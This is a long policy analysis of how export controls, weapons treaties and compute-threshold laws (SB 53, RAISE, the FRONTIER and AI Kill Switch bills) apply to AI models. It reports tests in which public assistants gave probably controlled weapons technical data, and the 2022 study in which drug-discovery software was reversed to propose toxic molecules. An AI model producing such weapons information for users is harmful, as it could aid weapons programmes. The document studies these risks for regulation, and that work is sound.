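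In the United States, officials can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence. *Don't Forget the Catch-All*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a foreign company that plans to send an American AI model to another company overseas. If BIS thinks someone might use the model to develop a missile, it can inform the company, orally or in writing, that the transfer needs a licence, which BIS would probably then refuse. Lawyers call the written version an "is informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that BIS is using these letters more often, including for exports of Nvidia products to China. In June 2026, one letter required a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. CSET also points out that the EAR restrict some activities of American citizens and companies wherever they are, so an American engineer abroad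 may need permission to help with a foreign project.

Of the four tests, only a catch-all can easily cover a general-purpose assistant or a civil specialist model. However, it works only if the exporter or the government learns about the customer's plans, and an assistant may have millions of customers. A restricted-access version is easier to supervise because the provider checks who its users are, but its limited availability makes it less likely to qualify for the exemption for products on general sale.

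Even a clear rule may be hard to enforce. Companies usually transfer models and data electronically, so customs officers have nothing physical to inspect. Authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove that a transfer took place. According to SIPRI, some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. SIPRI recommends clearer national guidance and new entries on control lists for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. It also suggests that states identify the military uses that deserve the strictest controls, such as use in fully autonomous weapons.

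### Controlled answers from an uncontrolled assistant

An assistant that is not on any control list can still produce controlled information. In late 2025, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued that American law already covers this output. The ITAR define technical data by its content and function, and the EAR take a similar approach to technology. A missile guidance diagram could therefore need a licence whether an engineer or a chatbot produced it.

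The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. The testers asked publicly available models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of the munitions list, and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

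These results show that the legal problem is real, but they are weak evidence of how much the answers would help a weapons programme, because nobody built the items to check whether the information was right. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how sensitive the answers were. A plausible but useless diagram would be little help to a weapons programme, though it might still look like controlled data. Models have improved considerably since then, so similar tests today would probably produce more accurate answers.

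Just Security argues that if an answer needs an export licence, the exporter should be the company that both develops and offers the model, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The foreign user is the recipient. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

Other lawyers are less sure that using a model from abroad involves an export. In June 2026, an article in Lawfare accepted that the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers model outputs, but found it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it unsettled whether a provider exports anything by answering a foreign user's prompt. The case for requiring a licence is stronger for a particular answer than for access to the model. Sending a foreign engineer a detailed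 radar design looks much like emailing a drawing, but helping the same engineer with a spreadsheet does not.

Just Security gives several reasons why the public-domain exemption may not cover an AI model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, or go beyond its sources. Some of its training data may not meet the legal definition of public information, which is narrower under the ITAR than under the EAR. A reply to one user is also not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

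It would be very difficult for a chatbot to comply with export controls. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document requires a licence, and the answer also depends on who receives the document and where. Sending controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, but sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. Giving it to a South African in the United States may count as a "deemed export", meaning the law treats the information as if it had left the country. A chatbot often has no reliable way to know a user's nationality or location. If it refused every question that touched on a controlled subject, it would be of little use to many engineers and students.

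The missile maker's engineers could run into the same problem. Giving an American engineer in the United States an answer about a missile sensor is not an export, but giving the same answer to a foreign colleague at the next desk might require a licence.

AI companies' own staff pose a related risk. Employees often use models before all the safeguards are in place, and many of them are foreign nationals. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use and which include staff screening, activity logs and regular audits. Restricted-access versions could use similar checks because they have fewer users. Public versions are harder to control. Safeguards against making pathogens may not detect requests about a controlled radar component, and blocking all requests about such components would make the assistant much less useful.

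The article proposes that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and accept that no filter will catch everything. The government should also consider whether foreign models can give the same answers. This approach seems more workable than treating every controlled answer as a violation. A fixed list of sensitive subjects would also give developers something definite to test, although the government might have to share parts of the list in confidence.

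### Published weights

Most export rules exempt published information, because controlling what everyone already has is futile and trying would hinder research. This makes sense for a textbook, but it has the odd result that a company that keeps its AI model's weights private and maintains strong protections may need a licence to send them abroad, while a company that posts the weights of an equally capable model online may not. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, for example, that the 2025 American rule on model weights excluded published ones.

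The exemption for published information is narrower for weapons tools. Under the EAR, information on a public website can count as published if there are no restrictions on passing it on. The ITAR instead have a fixed list of ways information can enter the public domain. The list in CustomsMobile's *Public domain* includes bookshops, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States and university research that is ordinarily published. It does not mention websites, although the government can approve a public release in any form. The missile maker therefore could not remove its recognition model from ITAR control just by uploading it.

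The EU's military list exempts public-domain technology under ML22 but has no matching exemption for software under ML21. If someone published a weapons model, whether its trained weights were exempt could therefore depend on whether they count as software or technology.

National controls also do little to restrict models released in other countries. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and that independent measures place it within one generation of the leading American models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. It also cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap may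 be different for weapons engineering, but a licence requirement is much less valuable if it delays access by a few months instead of preventing it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". The tests above suggest some of these chokepoints. Before publication, the developer has the only copies, and a government can still stop their release. After publication, if a defence company retrains the model on secret missile data, the public-domain exemption does not cover the modified version. Catch-all controls and the rules on American persons can also restrict help to a foreign weapons programme. But no export control can stop someone from running a downloaded model on a home computer.

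Requiring a licence before publication would be the most effective of these options and the most intrusive. A separate Just Security article opposes export controls on open models because developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the open access that makes such models useful. It adds that controls would do little about misuse within the country, and prefers to judge each model separately. This approach would spare small civil models, but the government would have to test each model before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

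### The free-speech objection

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. Even so, they describe restrictions on the open release of models as prior restraint.

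The main disagreement is about what model weights are. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts them with source code, which programmers use to express ideas to each other. Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues that large language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. The article concedes that this point is contestable.

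Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answer, such as naming Paul as the best Beatle, is hard to treat as one person speaking to another, because it may not be the opinion of anyone at the company that made the chatbot. The article still accepts that some laws on AI weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

The objection is probably weaker for a weapons tool than for an assistant. Few people would learn anything from the weights of the missile maker's recognition model, which only picks out ships, whereas people use a language model to read, write and argue about almost everything. A licensing law limited to models that developers built or modified for weapons would therefore be easier to defend than one that covered every powerful model.

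In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these might involve. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt ruling by a court. A licensing office for weights could follow similar rules, with published criteria and a fixed deadline. A private "is informed" letter that blocked publication indefinitely would be much harder to defend.

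## Chemistry and biology models built for civil research

Export controls often depend on whether a developer intended to make a weapon, and the developers of drug- and protein-design models usually intended them for medicine. Yet a model that identifies poisonous molecules so chemists can avoid them could also help someone look for poisons. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons address a similar problem with materials by banning purposes instead of particular substances. That approach is harder to apply to a model, because one model can serve many purposes at once and leaves little physical evidence of any of them.

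### The drug-discovery case of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, develops software for drug discovery. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, Ekins (2024), the company's chief executive, says it has three laboratories in about 2,000 square feet. In 2021 the company prepared a talk on how people might misuse such software. The talk was for a conference organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

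The company's software normally proposes molecules that might treat a disease and avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers had it seek toxic molecules instead. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the software then proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The software predicted that many of the molecules would be more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

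The exercise was very close to the company's ordinary work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers had already used the same software to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX. They later briefed the White House science office on their findings.

The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, so they did not create a weapon, contrary to Tech Brew's headline. The toxicity figures were only a model's predictions. A molecule predicted to be deadly may be impossible to make, or may break down too quickly to be useful to an attacker.

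In a reply the following month, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", given how many agents already exist. This is a good reason not to treat the 40,000 molecules as 40,000 new threats. Someone who wants a nerve agent can choose a known one, and must still survive making and storing it in order to release it. But a new agent could give an attacker one advantage, since inspectors and customs officers would not be looking for it.

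The software was neither military nor large, so it would have been missed by a test of its developers' original intent and by a compute threshold set for the largest language models. The reversed version is harder to classify because some export lists cover software modified for weapons work, but the researchers modified theirs as a warning.

### Treaties that ban a purpose

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer chemical weapons, according to the treaty text on PacLII, a legal database. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that the term covers any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose, a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes, which the OPCW lists with the treaty's other definitions, include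 industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this approach. It disinfects drinking water but is also a choking agent, so banning it would be absurd and ignoring it would leave an obvious gap in the treaty. The criterion allows a waterworks to store chlorine but prohibits an army from filling shells with it.

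Intent alone would be easy to lie about, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes this as an objective element alongside the test of intent. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

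The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has similar wording. Its first article bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that cannot be justified for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous virus that would be banned in a weapons programme. Toxins such as ricin, which living organisms produce, fall under both treaties.

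The main strength of these definitions is that they don't need updating when someone invents something new, with or without a model. The chemical treaty covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin or method of production. Any of the 40,000 molecules would become a chemical weapon as soon as someone produced it to poison people, even if no government knew of it.

However, the treaty's verification system relies on schedules of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors check, so a new agent could be illegal and still escape routine monitoring. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of expert advisers, suggests that the organisation use AI to map the chemicals that resemble known warfare agents. This would be much like the 2022 exercise, but its stated aim would be protection, which the treaty permits.

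### What the treaties mean for a model

A trained model is not a toxic chemical or a pathogen, so it cannot itself be a weapon under the main part of either definition. The chemical treaty also covers equipment specifically designed for use directly with chemical munitions. That might include the controls of a spray tank, but would not normally include software that a chemist used years earlier to choose a molecule.

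The ban on developing weapons is more useful because it applies whatever kind of model a government uses. Both treaties also forbid members from helping others acquire these weapons, and members of the chemical treaty must extend its prohibitions to people and companies on their territory.

Whether the treaties cover a purpose-built weapons tool depends on the weapon. Neither covers Luminary's submarine model. A model that a government commissioned to design nerve agents for its army would be part of a banned programme from the start, but one that designs antidotes for the same army would be legal. A drug-discovery model, a public chatbot and a restricted-access version for biomedical researchers are also legal until someone uses them to develop a chemical or biological weapon. The treaties treat all three the same, whatever safeguards they have, though the approval records for a restricted-access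 version could help show what a user intended.

Such records matter because the second half of the chemical test, on types and quantities, hardly works for software. An inspector can check whether the type and amount of chemicals at a factory fit its stated business, but a model has no comparable quantity to check. The same file could help both a hospital and a weapons programme, and a list of 40,000 molecules fits on a memory stick. Officials therefore have to judge intent from other evidence.

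The OPCW's advisers propose a list of warning signs that national authorities could use, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms or purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. Unusual queries are visible only if the model runs on a company's servers and the company keeps records. Purchases are visible even if someone runs a downloaded model at home, but the advisers warn that remote laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers over the internet, could make purchases less revealing.

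The advisers also want the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, especially those that do not check who their users are. They suggest that vendors verify customers' identities, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release. These measures are sensible but would be voluntary unless governments wrote them into national law.

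### Biology models and their safeguards

Biological models have developed quickly since 2022. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues divide the steps towards a biological weapon into those that general-purpose AI could help with and those that biological tools could. Broadly, assistants explain procedures, help plan work and troubleshoot failed experiments, while biological tools analyse or design things such as proteins. The two categories overlap, because some biological models are so adaptable that the report counts them as general-purpose AI. European law may classify them differently.

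Researchers have used one of these adaptable models to design the whole genome of a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues call this the first AI design on that scale. They also note that AI-generated designs often don't work, so scientists still have to test them in a laboratory.

Only some biological AI tools are worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 leading tools. Researchers rated 13 "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needs a closer look), and gave the other 29 neither rating. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5 percent of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. A regulator could examine those eight one by one, though the assessment covered only the state of the art at the time.

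Very few biology models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards in fewer than 3 percent of more than 360 models. The group's larger survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards in 3.2 percent. Most of the models with safeguards were leading language models. Of the leading language models, 95 percent had documented safeguards, compared with only 1.4 percent of the other models.

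The 1.4 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these models do nothing that would interest an attacker. A count of the dangerous models that have safeguards would be more useful. Villalobos and Atanasov say that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Epoch AI removes the safeguard details from its public database for security reasons. Epoch AI also did not assess whether the safeguards work.

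Part of the explanation is that universities produce most of these models, as Epoch AI found, and a university group is unlikely to have a safety department. The usual chatbot safeguards also fit these models badly. A chatbot company can run a classifier on its own servers to check each request, but a protein model may take a string of letters as its input, and many users run it on their own computers. Among biology models with safeguards, only 6 percent filter requests or answers during use. More rely on further training or on leaving dangerous data out of the original training.

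The developers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, and of the openly released version of ESM3 left certain data on viruses out of the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that such filtering can selectively weaken a model's abilities with viruses but is not a robust safeguard by itself. A rule should therefore not exempt a model merely because its developers filtered the data.

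Estimates differ on how many of these models have open weights. Bengio and colleagues say that most biological AI tools do, while Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23 percent of the models it surveyed. The two estimates cover different sets of models, and Epoch AI's may be too low. Epoch AI had a language model read the papers and count weights as open only if a paper explicitly said so, and some developers probably released weights without mentioning it. Of the models in Epoch AI's survey, 58 percent came with public code to run them and 46 percent with public training data. Only 3.8 percent were available solely through an online service, where the provider could refuse a user.

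Compute thresholds are a poor fit for these models. The largest biology training runs are still about a hundred times smaller than those of leading language models, and Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits progress more than computing power does. Peppin and colleagues (2025) note that American officials tried to allow for this with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The government later withdrew the order that contained it.

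Control over access is a more promising option. Google DeepMind, for example, makes its protein-design system AlphaProteo available only to selected researchers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes that developers rate a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. This would burden researchers who need the riskiest tools for vaccines and drugs, especially those at little-known institutions, who may find it harder to prove who they are. The framework would also not restrict tools that people have already downloaded.

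### Experts and novices

People disagree about whether biological tools or assistants add more risk, partly because the two would help different people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. AI could lower the barriers for people with little training, and it could raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping experts make something worse than they could without it.

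People who worry most about biological tools usually worry about misuse by experts. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes a sophisticated attacker using them to design a biological agent much more dangerous than anything in nature, with consequences as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that nobody could create such an organism without specialised design tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls the tools "a different threat surface to LLMs", and NTI's *Risky Business* criticises early risk assessments for overlooking what is distinctive about them.

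But an expert who wanted to use these tools for an attack would still need a laboratory, materials and time to test designs that often fail. Few groups have all of these, and those that do might prefer a known pathogen to an experimental one, much as von Csefalvay argued about chemicals.

People who worry more about assistants usually focus on novices, because they far outnumber experts. Many biological tools are hard to use without training, because users must choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the output, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot a question. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate risk, though it lists open biological tools as well as language models among the causes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

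That result comes from a test of knowledge, which does not measure whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work. Trials comparing people with and without an assistant test this more directly, but Bengio and colleagues describe the trial results as mixed. They also report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures as serious obstacles for novices, and that it is still debated whether AI mainly helps experts or novices.

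Regulators do not have to settle that debate before they act, because the two risks call for different measures. An assistant's provider cannot interview its millions of users, so it makes sense to screen their requests. A high-concern biological tool has far fewer users, many of them at institutions that can vouch for them, so checking users' identities makes more sense. Refusals that stop a novice may barely hinder a trained virologist, who can use a biological tool without a chatbot's help.

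AI agents, which can carry out long tasks and operate other software, complicate this arrangement. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that people will soon send biology questions to an agent, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. A novice could then benefit from a tool that only experts can use today. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests from June 2026 in which agents could already perform the first steps of choosing and operating biological tools.

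A regulator who tested the agent and the tool separately might approve both and miss what they can do together. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing them in combination and monitoring which tools an agent uses as well as what its user types. It also warns that protections inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough. Its members sell assistants and have an interest in sharing responsibility with others, but the advice is sound for agents that run on a company's servers. No company can monitor an open-weight agent or an open biological tool that someone runs on a private computer, so more then depends on screening by the firms that sell synthetic DNA. The Forum reports that upgraded screening software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has altered, but that developers will have to keep adapting it as design tools improve.

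## Computing-power thresholds in United States rules

Few biology models come under the main American laws on AI safety, because these laws apply only to models trained with a very large number of calculations. The usual threshold is 10^26, which has appeared in a presidential order, an export rule, two state laws and several bills in Congress. Lawmakers often justify it by citing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but it measures only how much computing went into a model.

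### Why regulators count calculations

Around 2020, researchers showed that language models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, both of which take more computing power. Some abilities also seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Gupta and Reddie write that these findings encouraged officials to look for a threshold that dangerous models would cross. The policy scholar Ben Buchanan also made the strategic argument that computing power gave the United States a lasting advantage, because few companies make advanced chips and governments can control chip exports.

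Counting calculations is also convenient because developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and a developer's intentions are hard to prove at any stage.

For a language model, a common estimate of the training calculations is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes in training. The six comes from about two calculations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

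6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 calculations

That is only 6 percent of 10^26. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens crosses the line:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 calculations

The formula is only a rough guide. Many recent models use just some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which the newer laws include.

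### The 2023 order and the 2025 rule on model weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American rule to use the figure. It concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that posed serious security risks or could easily be modified to do so. These risks included making it much easier for non-experts to design or use CBRN weapons. Safeguards against such uses did not exempt a model, including an assistant, from the definition.

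This definition depended on what a model could do, but officials needed a test they could apply immediately. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. Gupta and Reddie see this threshold as the basic flaw of the approach, because the order was meant to prevent certain harms but the reporting requirement depended on the amount of computing used in training.

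For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 calculations. Training the largest version of the protein model ESM3 took about 10^24, which is above the biological threshold but only about a hundredth of the general one. The order set no special threshold for purpose-built weapons tools trained on simulations of missiles or submarines, so they would have needed to reach the general threshold of 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

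Five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department had issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended export controls from advanced chips to the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. It also gave close allies easier access to chips, set quotas for most other countries, and imposed strict denials on rivals. An assistant and its restricted-access version would have needed the same licence, because they have the same weights.

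The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of the requirements were due to apply. According to Gupta and Reddie, officials cited the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations, and did not discuss the weapons risks the rule was meant to reduce. In December 2025 the government also agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of a clear definition of the danger. Because the rules had never specified which military uses they were meant to prevent, officials could relax them without showing that those uses had become less likely. A definition might have made the reversal harder to justify, but a new administration with other priorities could still have repealed a well-defined rule.

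### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the first state law on the most advanced models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.

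Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The law does not require these developers to have a licence, but they must publish a transparency report before or when releasing the model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

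A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Help with an ordinary missile or submarine does not count, however many people the weapon might kill.

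The definition excludes information that people could already get in a "substantially similar form" from a public source other than a foundation model. This is a simple uplift test, under which repeating a textbook does not count. The exclusion is less clear when a model combines facts from fifty papers into a working procedure that none of them contains. That procedure is probably not available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion.

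The law also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal laboratory uses an assistant to help design a nuclear warhead, the company that made the assistant does not have to treat that work as a catastrophic risk. But the company remains a frontier developer and must still address the risk that a terrorist might use the same model. The law does not mention the government's contractors, who would have to argue that their work counts as federal activity. It also does not mention allied governments, so their weapons programmes are not exempt.

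SB 53 therefore covers a large general-purpose assistant regardless of its protections. It also covers a restricted-access version, because the underlying model is the same and offering a model to a few approved customers counts as deploying it, unless they mainly develop or evaluate it. The law does not cover most purpose-built weapons tools and civil specialist models, which are usually much too small. A model that only predicts drag on a hull would be excluded at any size because it is not a foundation model.

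A contractor could also take someone else's frontier model and train it further on secret weapons data. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the contractor probably would not count as one. Its tool might still need an export licence because of its changes to the model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but that legislators later adopted California's test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended law in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

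The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording on CBRN weapons as California's law and the same exclusion for the federal government. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, though few of them could afford a model above the threshold.

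### Bills in Congress

Federal legislators have mostly kept the 10^26 figure. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and that Franklin said it focused on only a "handful of companies". The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers, such as incident reporting and audits, and its sponsors had SB 53 and the RAISE Act in mind.

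The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California does but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports, large ones would also need annual audits, and very large ones would need continuing assessment by a government-licensed independent organisation. A defence contractor with high aircraft revenues would not be covered unless it also trained a frontier model.

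The bill's definition of catastrophic risk adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is not publicly available. It keeps the exclusion for lawful federal activity. The federal bill would also count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident in itself, whereas California counts it only if it results in death or injury. This matters for weapons because a thief could use a stolen model for months before anyone was hurt.

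The Commerce Department could also suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a new finding. These powers would go well beyond the state laws but apply only to models above the threshold.

Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires them to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers get the same abilities from fewer calculations. Such improvements are a reason to lower a threshold meant to cover dangerous models, but only Congress could do that. Another bill has a similar limit. The energy secretary could propose replacing its 10^26 test, but Congress would have to approve the change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill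 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its thresholds in dollars instead. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and it would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. The company must also operate the system or a product containing it, offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

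As computing gets cheaper, a limit set in calculations covers more developers, while a limit set in dollars lets developers train larger models without being covered. Suppose a cloud provider charges two dollars an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. For $100 million, a developer gets about 7 × 10^25 calculations, slightly below the usual threshold. If the price halves, the same money buys about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it.

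The Kill Switch bill partly allows for this by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year. Officials would have to consider CBRN capabilities and how companies make model weights available, so they could in principle add a smaller but more dangerous system. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would remain exempt, including many university biology models.

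By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Abroad, the European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing-power threshold of 10^25, and China's draft control list of October 2026 uses 10^26.

### What the thresholds miss

In January 2026, Gupta and Reddie criticised the use of computing-power thresholds. They use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Their main evidence is that some militarily useful systems are very small. The Ukrainian army's models have only millions of parameters and run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with about one-fourteenth of the computing power of an H200 chip.

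Such models fall far below the threshold. As a rough example, if training an image-recognition model takes 30 billion calculations per image, and the developer runs a million images through it 100 times, the total is 3 × 10^18 calculations, or about one thirty-millionth of 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover this model would be impractical because it would also cover large numbers of student projects.

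Their other example is Zhousidun, the Chinese-origin dataset on American and allied destroyers. It is militarily useful because of its labelling, which takes expertise but little computing power. Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export rules.

These examples are strong evidence against using compute to measure military value, so they count more against export policy, which aims to slow rival armed forces, than against the state laws. California is trying to stop a private person from making a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. A small target-recognition model would not help anyone do that, and no state law could control which models the Ukrainian or Chinese armed forces train.

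Gupta and Reddie also argue that thresholds catch large models that pose no weapons risk. They give less evidence for this claim, describing such models only in general terms. The state laws avoid the most obvious mistakes by covering only foundation models, so a climate model would not qualify even if it took more than 10^26 calculations.

### A definition based on intent and capability

Gupta and Reddie want regulators to define "AI weaponization" before deciding what to control. Under their definition, either intentional use or "objective immediate capability" is enough for a system to count as weaponised.

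The part about intentional use separates a terrorist from a toxicologist who asks a model the same question. Gupta and Reddie think this is not enough, because intent is hard to prove and often becomes clear only after an attack. So they add the capability test, under which a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponised even if its developer only wanted to cure diseases.

The relevant effects include physical, digital and psychological harm. Digital harm includes destroying data and disabling infrastructure. Psychological harm includes propaganda or faked official messages, but only on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt important civic processes. A system also counts if it creates an "asymmetric advantage" in a conflict, for instance by letting a small force neutralise a larger one.

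Finally, the definition includes systems that "materially facilitate" any of these effects by greatly reducing the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. It would therefore apply to design tools, which the law on weapons reviews largely leaves out. Gupta and Reddie present their definition as an extension of that law, which also covers effects and foreseeable use, but the definition is considerably wider.

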